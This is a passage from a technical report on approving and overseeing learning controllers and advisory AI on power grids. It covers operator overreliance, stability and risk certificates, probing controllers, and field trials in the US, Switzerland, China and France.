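The results for inexperienced staff also count against a benefit NERC claimed in 2024, when it told the Department of Energy that AI tools would ease a shortage of skilled staff by letting less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. Advisory AI is justified by the safeguard of giving a person the final say, and that safeguard protects best when the person could have made the decision alone. A utility that used advisory AI to manage with junior operators would weaken it.

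Supervising a machine also makes it harder to take over when the machine fails. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found in 1995 that people who had relied on an expert system for a navigation task took longer to decide once it failed and understood the situation less well. The problem was smaller when people had kept more of the decision. This supports advisory systems over full automation, provided the operators are actually making the decisions.

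The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows a similar effect. Alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed without warning early that afternoon, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected, the operators had seen no alarm for it. They continued to take the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy while several major lines went out of service. The blackout affected about 50 million people. The alarm software neither learned nor gave advice, and other failures contributed, but the operators missed events for much the same reason as Skitka's students.

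Explanations may not be enough to prevent overreliance on AI, though they are a popular remedy and CISA advises operators to ask for them. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think first, for example by making them choose an answer before they saw the AI's. The designs that forced thinking reduced overreliance more, but people liked them less. They also take time, so they would suit day-ahead scheduling better than responding to an overloaded line.

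CISA also recommends training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors. Ofgem points out that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much. Too little trust can also cause a blackout, if an operator ignores good advice during an emergency.

### Advice that works as control

If operators accept every recommendation, the advisory system controls the grid, with a short delay. Suppose it makes 50 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, which is one every 20 days. If operators followed dangerous advice as often as the students in Skitka's study did, about 65% of the time, one would take effect about every 31 days. The human check would help, but no grid operator would accept that rate from an automatic controller.

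The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a comparable problem in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which concerned a German agency that calculates credit scores and leaves the lending decision to banks. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. An approver could apply the same test to a control room by looking at how strongly operators rely on the advice, whatever the supplier calls the product.

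An approver could not rely on the acceptance rate alone, because a high rate could mean either that the system is very good or that operators have stopped paying attention. To tell the difference, a utility could plant bad recommendations in a training simulator and count how many its operators reject. It would need to repeat the test, because attention may fade as the system builds a good record.

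Learning can make the problem worse. Some systems might count an accepted recommendation as a success and train on it. Once operators accept everything, such a system gets only positive feedback, whatever it recommends. To avoid this, the owner would have to train it on what happened to the grid after each recommendation.

An advisory system therefore still needs testing, a record of its versions, and limits on what it can recommend. If a control room accepts advice that halves the response of the ten plants in the droop example, the grid loses as much support as if the controllers had learned the change themselves, and the planners need a new model either way. But the owner would find it harder to argue that it never "made" a change under MOD-026-2, because an employee approved the change on a known date.

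## Whether mathematical guarantees survive changes in the grid

If a proof covered every change a controller could learn, planners would not need a new model after each one. Supporters of approved limits rely on such proofs. Supporters of fixed versions reply that a proof applies to one particular grid, while the real grid changes whenever a line closes, a power station shuts down or the wind drops.

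Researchers use "guarantee" to mean at least three things. A stability proof shows that disturbances die out under every controller in some class, so an operator could in principle approve the whole class. A risk bound allows some violations of a limit but caps how often they occur. An estimate from simulations gives a failure rate, with a margin of error, for the conditions the engineers sampled.

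### Proofs of stability

Most stability proofs rely on a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures how disturbed the system is. If the number is zero only when the system is at rest, and shrinks at every step, the disturbance must die out. In the earlier example, the square of the voltage deviation can serve as this function. It falls to a quarter at each step with a gain of 1 on the original grid, but quadruples with a gain of 3 on the weakened grid.

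Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, built such a condition into the training of a neural network. The network tells wind turbines how much extra power to supply when frequency falls. The researchers first calculated near-ideal responses to many sudden load changes, using a simplified model with four quantities: generator speed, engine power, valve position and turbine speed. They then trained the network to imitate those responses, on condition that a matrix *P* existed for which

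*x*ᵀ*Px* shrinks at every step

where *x* lists the four deviations. The nonlinear elements of a neural network are hard to handle exactly, so the proof uses only the fact that each element's output stays between two straight lines. This reduces the condition to matrix inequalities that standard software can check.

The test was a detailed simulation of a 33-node microgrid with two 2-megawatt diesel generators and three 1-megawatt wind turbines. After a sudden shortfall of 0.75 megawatts, frequency fell to about 59.35 hertz without the network, but only to about 59.5 hertz, the safety limit, with it.

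The proof shows that the frequency settles, but not that it stays above 59.5 hertz. In the simplified model, some runs dipped slightly below that limit because the network imitated the ideal responses imperfectly. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit to compensate. The simplified model also has one generator and one turbine, while the test microgrid had several of each. The network learns only offline and is then frozen. If a diesel generator disconnects, the inertia and droop in the model change, and someone has to check the inequalities again.

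A broader proof, for a controller that keeps learning in service, comes from Cui, Shi and colleagues, in *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Frequency Control*. Their controller has a fixed part and a learning part. The fixed part can be ordinary droop control or any other rule that does nothing at zero deviation and pushes harder as the deviation grows. The learning part cancels predictable swings in load and renewable output, using features such as temperature, wind speed and time of day:

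reduction in power = fixed response(*ω*) + *φ* · *a*
rate of change of *a* = *ω* × *Aφ*

Here *ω* is the frequency deviation, *φ* the list of features, *a* the learned weights and *A* the speed of learning. If frequency tends to be high when the sun is strong, the weight on sunshine rises until the controller removes the excess.

The Lyapunov function in this proof adds the energy in the frequency and angle deviations to the squared error in the weights. That error is unknown, but the update rule cancels the terms containing it. The total then falls at a rate of at least *Dω*² at each connection point, where *D* is the natural damping. Frequency therefore returns to normal while the weights are still changing.

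The proof does not use particular values for inertia or line strength, so the same controller could stay in place after a line outage if the new grid has a suitable resting state. But the guarantee holds only if the grid starts close enough to that state, and the allowed distance has to be recalculated for the new grid. The model also assumes that lines lose no power and voltages stay constant.

The assumption about the features is harder to meet. The variation in load has to be an exact weighted sum of the chosen features, with constant weights. Cui and colleagues recommend including many features to make this more likely, but a new data centre with erratic demand might not fit any of them. Their controller outperformed existing methods on simulated grids with 39 and 145 buses (a bus is a point where lines, generators and loads connect). But in the 39-bus test, they represented the load's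 variations as sine waves, which are unusually easy to describe with a few features.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not show that the weights reach their correct values. It also sets no limit on how far frequency may fall or how much power the learning part may demand. A planner would know that frequency eventually recovers, but would still need a current dynamic model to predict the first few seconds after a fault.

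### Disturbing the grid in order to learn it

The controller just described learns how load varies, but it would need different data to learn how the grid responds to its actions. A controller that holds the voltage steady records little except small deviations, so to find out what a larger correction would do, it has to make deliberate changes to its output, which engineers call probes.

In the voltage example, the controller wants to know *b*, how strongly the voltage responds to a correction. Customers switching appliances on and off also move the voltage. If this noise has a standard deviation of *s*, then *N* probes of size *q* leave a typical error in *b* of about

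*s* / (*q* × √*N*)

With noise of 0.2 percent, four probes of one unit reduce the error to 0.1. Probes half that size disturb customers less each time, but the controller needs 16 of them to reach the same error.

Alduaij and Weng, in *Online Voltage Regulation with Minimum Disturbance for Distribution Grid without System Knowledge*, tried to keep this disturbance small. Their controller is for local networks whose utility has no reliable model. It first applies a series of random settings to the devices that supply reactive power and makes an initial estimate of how the network responds. It then uses that estimate to regulate the voltage, adding random probes that become smaller and rarer. With the researchers' parameters, and ignoring a small offset at the start, probes fall at about hours 10, 14, 20, 28 and 40. After the probe at hour 217, the next comes at hour 304, more than three days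 later.

The guarantee concerns "regret", which is how much worse the controller performs than one that knew the network from the start. Performance is measured by combining voltage deviations with control effort. The theorem bounds the expected total regret by a constant, so the average regret per hour tends to zero. The controller can still perform badly on the first day. In a simulated 123-bus network, the probing controller regulated voltage worse in the early hours than one that stopped probing after its first estimate, but better by about hour 100. Probes that never shrank disturbed the voltage throughout.

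The schedule works because the network's average response is assumed constant in the proof. Suppose a line outage at hour 220 doubles *b* from 0.5 to 1. The controller updates its estimate only when it probes, so it would use the old value until hour 304. If it had already made 15 probes of equal size, one more would raise the estimate only to about 0.53, because 15 of the 16 probes would predate the outage. The real probes shrink over time, so the correction would be even smaller.

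Engineers could make the controller stop relying on old data and keep probing the grid. It would detect the outage sooner, but customers would experience the disturbance indefinitely, and the bound on total regret would no longer apply. An approver therefore has to choose between a controller that eventually stops disturbing the grid and one that can follow changes in it.

The controller also became unstable when Alduaij and Weng increased the random variation in customers' power use beyond a critical level. They ran all their tests in simulation, including one on a simplified model of a real network in Phoenix, Arizona. Approved limits for such a controller would need to cover the size and timing of its probes as well as its gains. Neighbouring controllers would also need to be coordinated, because each one's probes add noise to the other's measurements.

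### How often a limit may be broken

Transmission operators follow the "N-1" rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single line or other major component. To check this, a computer runs a full power-flow calculation for each outage and repeats the calculations as conditions change. To save time, operators use a quick approximation to decide which outages look safe enough to skip.

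A learning controller can make this shortcut dangerous by moving the grid into conditions where the approximation fails. Manoharan (2026) tested the approximation on a 1,354-bus system in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. After a change of controller, about a third of the outages that the approximation marked as safe overloaded a line. Adding a 10 percent safety margin made no difference. A threshold calibrated on past data did worse, as 67 percent of the outages it skipped caused overloads.

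The proposed alternative checks a fresh random sample every time the controller makes a decision:

1. The approximation ranks all outages by how dangerous they look.
2. The computer runs the full calculation for a small random sample.
3. Starting with the safest-looking outages, it finds the largest group it can skip while being 90 percent confident that no more than 15 percent of the group cause an overload.
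4. It runs the full calculation for every outage outside that group.

The sample comes from present conditions, so the bound holds however much the controller has changed the grid. A poor approximation only makes the computer check more outages. In one test on a 300-bus system, Manoharan replaced conventional dispatch with a controller that minimised cost and ignored possible outages. The share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30 to 61 percent. Of the outages skipped under the old threshold, 16.6 percent would have overloaded a line, compared with 4.3 percent under the new method. The new method had to run 84 percent of the full calculations. In the main tests, where the grid was under stress but the controller did not change, it avoided between 29 and 75 percent of the full calculations.

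A budget of 15 percent is generous for a rule that allows no overloads. If the computer skipped 1,000 outages, up to 150 of them could cause overloads without breaching the bound. The 90 percent confidence also applies to each decision separately, so a controller that decides every five minutes could exceed the budget in about 29 of its 288 decisions a day. In the main tests, about 1 percent of unchecked outages or fewer caused overloads, but an approver who relies on the certificate can assume only the 15 percent bound.

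Stricter budgets need larger samples. If the sample contains no overloads, its minimum size is

ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − budget)

At 90 percent confidence, the computer has to calculate 15 outages for a budget of 15 percent, 45 for 5 percent and 230 for 1 percent. The 118-bus test system has only 173 outages to check, so at 1 percent the computer has to calculate all of them and the method saves no computation. Manoharan, of the Electric Power Research Institute, presents the method as a screening tool that does not replace a full check where policy requires one.

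The method covers overloaded lines but not voltage limits, and it assumes the power-flow model is correct. Checking 268 outages took about 3 seconds in full and 0.8 seconds with screening, which is fast enough for adjusting the output of power stations but too slow for inverters. Manoharan did not test a trained learning controller. Even so, the method suits periodic retraining better than a one-off certificate does, because it checks each decision rather than the software that made it. If a new version is installed between two decisions, the method checks that version's first decision.

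### Estimates from sampled simulations

The French transmission operator, RTE, could use a certificate now, because it wants to know how likely its new NAZA controllers are to let a line overload in situations they should be able to handle. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes these controllers, which RTE is installing on its 63- and 90-kilovolt lines. Each controller covers about ten substations. Every 15 seconds, it predicts the flows in its zone and decides whether to limit renewable output, use batteries or reconfigure the lines. Despite the word "adaptive" in its name, it follows a fixed algorithm and does not learn.

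RTE could test this with random simulations, but it would need many because failures should be rare. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 leads to failure, engineers would need about 3,000 simulations without a single failure. To show the same for one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 simulations. Those would take 208 days on one computer at a minute each, and RTE's realistic simulations can take several minutes.

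In *Certification of MPC-based zonal controller security properties using accuracy-aware machine learning proxies*, Houdouin, Ruiz and colleagues (2024) used a statistical model called a Gaussian process to avoid most of the simulations. The model predicts the result of a new scenario from similar ones that the computer has already simulated, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In the later version of the method, it predicts the load on the busiest line as a share of the line's limit. A prediction of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05 is far enough below 1 that the computer can skip the simulation. A prediction of 0.95 with the same standard deviation leaves a 16 percent chance of an overload, so the computer runs the simulation.

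This first test used an invented simulator with constant loads and no reactive power, and the controller could only reduce renewable output. The follow-up, *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators*, added a more realistic feature that exposed a flaw. The load on a line rises with the wind until the controller steps in, and then stays level. If the first few simulations all came from the rising part, the statistical model extended the straight line with great confidence and never selected the simulations that would have revealed the mistake. RTE's engineers solved this by adding uncertainty at the start and reducing it with each scenario.

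An early version of the follow-up reported avoiding over 98 percent of simulations, running only 36 for 2,000 scenarios, but the test grid had one line and one generator. On a model of a real French zone, the method avoided about 90 percent of simulations and misclassified 0.34 percent of scenarios. The simulator was still simple, and the controller in it could not fail, so the correct failure rate was zero. The method estimated 0.3 percent, while two rival methods that ran fewer simulations estimated 0.9 and 8.1 percent. The test shows that the method raises few false alarms, but not whether it can find rare failures, because there were none to find.

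A controller that keeps learning would cause the same overconfidence. Old simulations would describe earlier versions of it, and the extra uncertainty would have faded by the time its behaviour changed. Engineers would have to start over with each version.

Sampling can also show how much room a controller has for improvement. Chertkov (2026), in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, first simulates an existing controller to find its cost, which combines control effort with how far the grid strays from its resting state. The next step gives the grid imaginary extra controllers, which makes the best possible cost calculable. No real controller can do better than that, so the difference between the two costs is the most that a better controller could save. Chertkov calls the method "completion", and applied it to a simple generator controller after a large load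 had disconnected:

| Random power fluctuations | Weight on each generator's effort | Largest possible saving, 39 buses | Largest possible saving, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every bus | Equal | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Different between buses | Equal | 32.5% | 39.1% |
| Different between buses | Matched to local fluctuations | 3.5% | 1.2% |

The jump from 2.8 to 39.1 percent shows how much such a certificate depends on the assumed conditions. The drop to 1.2 percent came mostly from a tighter lower bound, and the controller's own cost hardly changed. Chertkov cannot tell whether the 39.1 percent reflects a poor controller or a loose bound.

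The grid can be at risk even when the possible saving is small. In the 118-bus case with a possible saving of 2.8 percent, about 29 percent of simulated runs crossed a 90-degree angle difference on some line, the threshold Chertkov uses for a threat to synchronism. The certificate does not cover this risk, though the test deliberately put the grid under heavy stress. The model spans three seconds and leaves out governors, voltage changes, losses and protection. The lower bound is a simulation estimate because the rigorous version was too weak to be useful.

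An approver could still use the result to decide whether learning is worthwhile. If a fixed controller's cost is already within 2.8 percent of the best possible, a learning controller can improve on it by no more than that on the same measure.

### What has to be redone, and who accepts the result

The methods differ in whether the controller may keep learning, and in what a lasting change to the grid requires:

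| Method | Controller in service | After a line closes for good |
|---|---|---|
| Kamal and colleagues | Trained, then frozen | Check the stability inequalities again |
| Cui and colleagues | Still learning | Recalculate the safe starting conditions |
| Alduaij and Weng | Still learning | Start probing again |
| Manoharan | Any, if each decision stands until the next | Update the power-flow model |
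| Houdouin and colleagues | Fixed | Run new simulations |
| Chertkov | Fixed | Recalculate both costs |

Freezing a controller does not preserve its certificate when the grid changes. Every method in the table needs some new work after the line closes, which weakens the case for fixed versions. But an operator with a frozen controller only has to monitor the grid, whereas an operator with a learning controller also has to check that the controller is still of the kind that the proof covers.

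The two proofs that allow learning in service cover controllers that can adjust only a set of numbers inside a formula the designers fixed in advance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the wider field, concentrates on learning that takes place before the controller goes into operation. It lists no built-in guarantee for reinforcement learning without a model of the system. An operator who wants both a neural network that keeps learning in service and a stability proof would have to get the proof from a separate component, such as a safety filter.

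No grid operator is known to have accepted any of these certificates as grounds for approving a learning controller. RTE comes closest, since it runs the grid and is developing the certificate for its own equipment. But it was already installing NAZA controllers while the method still ran on a simple simulator, so the certificate cannot have been a condition for installing the first ones. RTE also looks for weaknesses that a failure rate for the algorithm would miss. Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun (2026), in *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems*, link simulators of the electricity network, the communication network and the controller to see how the whole system copes when messages fail. If NAZA lets a line overload, the substations' own protection remains as a last resort.

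## What field trials have shown

Like RTE, other grid companies have tried new kinds of controller on real networks without waiting for a mathematical certificate. Trials in North America, Switzerland and China have tested the control of oscillations, voltage and power plant dispatch. In the best-documented trials, the controller either had fixed settings or learned away from the equipment, so these trials are better evidence of how utilities test an unfamiliar controller than of what happens when one keeps learning.

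### Four unattended weeks on the Pacific DC Intertie

The most thorough trial took place on the Pacific DC Intertie, a 3,220-megawatt direct-current line between the Pacific Northwest and Los Angeles. Generators in the north of the western grid tend to swing against those in the south, and each swing lasts a little under three seconds. Poorly damped swings contributed to the break-up of the western grid in 1996, and utilities guard against them mainly by sending less power than their lines could carry.

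Sandia National Laboratories, Montana Tech and the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that operates the northern end of the line, built a controller to damp these swings. It follows a simple rule, which Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues describe in *Design and Implementation of a Wide-Area Damping Controller*:

extra power sent south = *K* × (northern frequency − southern frequency)

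When the northern generators run slightly fast, the line carries more power south, which slows them and speeds up the southern ones. Engineers set the gain *K* by hand, and the controller did not learn.

Even so, the controller needed a great deal of evidence. The team ran hundreds of simulations, including some on a 31,419-bus model of the western grid. Between 2009 and 2018, engineers also ran nearly 100 tests, varying the power on the line without feedback and measuring the grid's response. The controller first operated the line in September 2016, in tests that BPA coordinated with the Los Angeles utility and the regional reliability body, WECC. Over two days, the team raised the gain from 6 to 12 megawatts per millihertz and the limit on the controller's output from 35 to 125 megawatts.

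The team used the Northwest's 1,400-megawatt braking resistor to start a swing. The damping ratio, a measure of how quickly swings die out, was 11.2 percent without the controller and 15.7 percent with it. At those ratios, each swing was about 49 percent as large as the one before without the controller, and about 37 percent as large with it.

A supervisory system could disconnect the controller at any time. *Open-Loop Testing Results for the Pacific DC Intertie Wide Area Damping Controller* (Pierre, Wilches-Bernal and colleagues, 2017) lists the system's checks for repeated or missing data, long delays, lost satellite timing and abnormal frequencies. A separate watchdog circuit monitored the computers, and operators had a stop button. In each case, the controller's signal ramped down to zero and the line returned to its ordinary schedule. This fallback was easy to arrange because the grid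 had always run without the controller.

The team planned an unattended test for June 2017 but cancelled it to give BPA time for more simulations. The test ran from 24 May to 21 June 2018, with the limit cut to 25 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the line's capacity. The gain was 12, so a frequency difference of about 2 millihertz was enough to reach the limit. Several disturbances occurred during the test, including two faults on the line itself. In their final report, *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (2019), Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues found that the controller responded correctly and did no harm. They compared one fault with a similar one earlier that spring, when the controller was disconnected, and described the improvement as not especially dramatic.

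BPA made the unattended test safe by allowing the controller so little power that the test could provide little evidence about its benefits. A learning controller would also learn less from such small actions. By the formula in the previous section, a controller that uses 25-megawatt probes instead of 125-megawatt ones needs 25 times as many probes to learn the grid's response equally well.

As with the export limits on home batteries, a limit on power does not rule out harmful swings. When the team made the line's power oscillate by 20 megawatts at 0.4 hertz, close to the grid's natural frequency, the swings spread to the lines between Oregon and California. A larger oscillation at 1 hertz had much less effect there. A controller that learned the wrong timing could therefore cause widespread swings without exceeding 25 megawatts.

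The tests are most useful for approving limits. They showed that a gain between 9 and 12 was reliable, that anything above 14 left too small a safety margin, and that the line's controls would probably become unstable near 28. An algorithm that learned to damp the main swing faster would tend to raise the gain towards those higher values. Engineers know where to stop it only because they spent years measuring how the line and the grid respond.

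The controller was still a prototype at the end. After three rounds of tests, the US Department of Energy (2017) listed research tasks that remained before regular use, and the 2019 report described the benefits the controller could bring "once operational".

### Sixteen solar inverters in Switzerland

AEW Energie, which distributes electricity to about 100,000 people in northern Switzerland, has run a more modest controller around the clock since December 2022. Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization*. The controller adjusts how much reactive power 16 solar inverters supply or absorb. AEW pays a penalty if reactive power flows the wrong way at its connection to the higher-voltage grid, and earns a small reward if it flows the right way.

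The controller repeats a short cycle:

1. It receives new voltage and power measurements once a minute.
2. It works out which small change in the inverters' settings would reduce AEW's costs most.
3. It restricts the change so that the inverters and the voltages should stay within their limits.
4. It sends the new settings, waits for the next measurements and starts again.

The controller keeps correcting the inverters' settings from measurements, so it does not need a full model of the network. It needs only an estimate of how strongly each voltage responds to a change in reactive power (*b* in the earlier voltage example). Software could learn this quantity during operation, but Ortmann and colleagues calculated it once and kept it constant, so the controller itself did not change as it adjusted the inverters throughout the day.

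If measurements stop for five minutes, the controller commands the inverters to stop exchanging reactive power. The inverters also stop this exchange on their own if the controller's commands stop arriving. Staff can switch the controller off or choose the settings by hand.

The first months of operation revealed problems that a simulation could easily have missed. At low output, the inverters sometimes supplied reactive power when the controller had set them to absorb it, because older rules required accuracy only above 5 percent of rated power. New settings also took about four minutes to take effect. The German standard that Ortmann and colleagues cite allows a voltage violation to last only one minute, so they recommend that future versions take measurements at least every ten seconds.

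The feedback worked despite both problems, but a learning algorithm might have learned the wrong thing from the same data. With a new setting every minute and a four-minute delay, an algorithm that attributed each voltage change to the latest setting would be off by about four settings. It could then learn that a helpful action was harmful.

The voltage never left its permitted range, so the trial did not test the voltage limits. The account of how the controller came into use mentions no outside body. AEW tried it on its own network, and two AEW employees co-wrote the paper.

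### Reinforcement learning in Chinese control centres

The Chinese trials used controllers that did learn. In a 2019 presentation, *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang discussed how to design a "self-learning agent" for dispatching and controlling the grid. Jiangsu Electric Power installed software of this kind in its control centre that November. Every five minutes, the software received a snapshot of the 45-substation grid around the city of Zhangjiagang and chose voltage targets for 12 generators. The aim was to keep voltages within limits and reduce energy lost in the lines.

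*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes software that was retrained periodically. Several copies trained in parallel with different settings, with updates twice a week, and the best one went into use. Over six weeks, the software gave valid instructions for 99.41 percent of 7,249 snapshots. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 of those snapshots, and the software corrected all but five.

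These figures come from a power-flow program that calculated what would have happened if the generators had followed the instructions. A pilot in which the software would actually switch equipment in one small zone was still under way when the paper appeared.

The results also leave out part of the period, since one snapshot every five minutes for six weeks would make about 12,000, not 7,249. Diao and colleagues used only snapshots for which the power-flow calculation reached a solution, which may explain some of the gap. If so, the missing snapshots could include some of the most unusual conditions. The researchers also describe duplicating and shuffling the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so many test cases had probably appeared in training.

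A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes reinforcement learning look less necessary. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, took 10,433 snapshots from Jiangsu and kept 1,000 for testing. They compared several ways of choosing the generators' voltages:

| Method | Test cases left unsolved | Average attempts per solved case |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 13 | 12 |
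| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, always its first choice | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation of successful random choices | 21 | 1 |

Choosing at random solved the most cases, but it took up to 1,000 attempts at each, which nobody would try on a real grid. The trained networks were faster. A network that imitated successful choices did about as well as reinforcement learning and took less time to train, so an approver might ask whether a task needs a complicated learning method.

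*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes later work in a provincial control centre in East China on software that is trained offline and then updated periodically, ideally every day. As an added safeguard, a power-flow calculation checks each proposed action against the latest state of the grid before anyone applies it. In one test, the software adjusted up to 150 generators and brought five heavily loaded routes below 90 percent of their limits, without changing any generator's output by more than 5 percent.

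The check resembles a safety filter, but it examines only the steady state after the action, so it would miss an oscillation before the system settles. The published results again come from recorded snapshots, although the existing automatic voltage control was operating when the control centre recorded them.

A more recent pilot did act on equipment. State Grid Zhejiang is testing an "adaptive" dispatch system that uses reinforcement learning in Xinchang County, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). On 12 June 2026, solar output rose so high that power began to flow backwards through the local network. The system ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five lines were operating, and the reverse flow ended.

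This is the clearest known case of reinforcement learning operating a public distribution network, but Xinhua does not report whether the system was still learning, what limits it had or who approved it. Xinhua reports that local use of renewable energy rose by about 32 percent in a year, though better weather or new solar panels could have caused part of the increase.

### Adaptation inside power plants

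Controllers that adapt while they run have a longer history in power plants. In 1993, Om Malik and colleagues reported tests of an adaptive power system stabiliser on a 400-megawatt thermal generator, connected to the grid and fully loaded. The stabiliser kept estimating a simple model of the generator from recent measurements and used that model to recalculate its gains. The manufacturer ABB later offered an adaptive stabiliser as an option with its generator voltage regulators.

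These stabilisers show that a controller can adapt in service when the scope of adaptation is narrow. Each one adjusts a few numbers inside a fixed formula and acts through a small signal to one generator's voltage regulator. An engineer can limit that signal and switch the stabiliser off without stopping the plant. This evidence does not show how a large neural network would behave in the same role.

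Manufacturers have also used machine learning to tune gas turbines. Siemens reported that its software cut a turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions by a further 10 to 15 percent after experts had tuned it. GE says its tuning software tracks changes in the weather, the fuel and the condition of the turbine, and sends new combustion settings every two seconds. These adjustments concern a grid operator mainly if they also change how the plant responds to grid frequency.

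Solar and battery inverters are a newer candidate. One method, data-enabled predictive control, uses recorded data in place of a model of the grid. The controller finds combinations of past measurements that match the last few moments, then uses what happened next in those recordings to predict the effect of each possible command. In *LQR Learning Pipelines*, a set of slides from October 2024, Florian Dörfler of ETH Zurich mentions that this method had run two weeks earlier on a 100-kilowatt inverter connected to the European grid. The slides do not state how long the test lasted, what limits applied, who approved it, or whether the controller updated its data while running.

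*A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) includes a way for grid-connected inverters to adapt online. Dörfler's slides present a related method that continuously improves its gains, with a guarantee of stability. The guarantee requires an initially stable controller, bounded noise and constant probing, and customers would have to accept a small, permanent disturbance from the probing.

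### Real hardware on a simulated grid

Laboratory tests can include faults and mistakes that no utility would allow on a live network. In a common arrangement, a computer simulates the grid in real time, an amplifier reproduces the simulated voltage, and a real inverter responds to it. Sensors feed the inverter's current back into the simulation.

Karagiannopoulos, Vasilakis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Verification of Self-Adapting Data-Driven Controllers in Active Distribution Grids*, used this arrangement to test a commercial solar inverter with a self-adapting voltage controller. They first calculated the best settings for a month of summer conditions, then used machine learning to condense them into a curve that relates voltage to reactive power. The controller follows the curve and corrects it when conditions no longer match the training data:

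- If the average voltage over five minutes is too high, the whole curve shifts so that the inverter absorbs more reactive power.
- If the voltage is still too high after another five minutes, the curve shifts again.
- Once the voltage is safely below the limit, the original curve returns.

The team then added a solar plant that the training had not included. A single shift was enough to deal with the resulting high voltage. In simulations of a full month, the voltage peaked at 1.052 times nominal with the self-adapting controller, 1.051 after complete retraining, and 1.071 with no control. All three exceeded the limit of 1.05, the first two only slightly.

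Karagiannopoulos and colleagues avoided online learning because it offered no formal guarantee that the voltage would stay within limits. An approver can examine their rule in full, and the shifts cannot exceed the inverter's capacity. But a simple rule can still make a controller switch back and forth between curves. Suppose the original curve leaves the voltage at 1.055 and the shifted curve lowers it to 1.045. If the rule counts 1.045 as safely below the limit, it restores the original curve, the voltage rises again, and the cycle repeats every few minutes.

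In another laboratory test, reported in *Quadratic Regularization of Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2020), researchers injected random noise into a power converter to collect data, then switched on a controller based on that data. The converter's output rose from zero to 30 percent of its rating in 0.02 seconds, as instructed. But to make the calculation fast enough, the researchers left out the limits on the converter's inputs and outputs, and an approver would want to examine those limits first.

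In *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids*, Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues (2019) compared three voltage controllers on a real feeder set up for experiments, a setting between the laboratory and normal service. The controller that relied on a detailed model broke the voltage limits because the model was inaccurate. As at Odessa, the controller that failed had not changed. The feedback method that AEW later adopted kept within the limits.

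### Who was learning, and who gave permission

The field trials since 2016 compare as follows:

| Trial | Did it act on equipment? | Did it change while in use? | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific DC Intertie | Yes | No | BPA, in coordination with the Los Angeles utility and WECC |
| AEW, Switzerland | Yes | No | AEW |
| Jiangsu | Not in the published results | Retrained twice a week | Jiangsu Electric Power |
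| East China | Not in the published results | Updated periodically | A provincial control centre |
| Xinchang | Yes | Not reported | State Grid Zhejiang |
| 100-kilowatt inverter | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

None of the six trials is known to have used a controller that learned online while operating equipment. Two used fixed controllers, two relied on periodic retraining, and the public accounts of the other two are too brief to tell. Six trials are too few to support a general rule, and manufacturers may have run many others that they never described publicly. Still, these trials do not show that online learning works on the grid, and the adaptive stabilisers, which come closest to showing it, learn very little.

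In the five cases where the responsible organisation is known, it was the company or agency that ran the network, so it could watch the controller closely, switch it off and accept the risk itself. BPA and Jiangsu Electric Power also helped to pay for the work. A grid operator is in a weaker position when a solar developer wants to connect a learning controller that the operator did not design and cannot inspect. No trial here sets a precedent for that kind of approval.

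### What a quiet month leaves open

Four weeks without a failure is weak evidence about rare failures. A controller that failed at random once every nine days, on average, would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 28 days without an incident. To rule out a failure rate of one in ten years with the same confidence, it would have to run for 30 years without failing. Thirty controllers could collect that experience in a year if they stayed identical and faced independent conditions, but controllers that learned separately would soon differ.

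Retraining also divides the evidence among several versions of the controller, as it does for advisory systems. At two updates a week, the six weeks in Jiangsu would cover about 12 versions, with roughly 600 snapshots each.

Short trials also tend to miss the disturbances that matter most. If such disturbances were as rare as the two near Odessa, a 28-day trial would have about a 7 percent chance of including one. BPA chose a demanding season, because heavy summer flows from Canada to California tend to weaken the damping of the main swing, but it could not control whether a major blackout occurred during the trial. A supervisor that disconnects the controller whenever conditions look abnormal protects the grid, but it leaves few records of how the controller would behave in those conditions.

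The published record probably makes these controllers look better than they are, because the people who built them wrote most of the accounts and utilities have little reason to publicise a trial that went badly. One documented failure occurred on the Pacific DC Intertie, where engineers first tried to damp the swings in the 1970s. Their controller, which used only local measurements, calmed the main swing but made some faster ones worse, and it never entered regular service. To find out why, the later team had to read old reports and interview the engineers who had run the project.

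## What utilities buy, and whether they notice model updates

Several companies in those trials helped build their own controllers, so they knew when the software changed. Most utilities buy software from a supplier, which may keep changing it after the sale. A utility can't follow an approved procedure for changes if it never learns about them.

### Mostly forecasts and call centres

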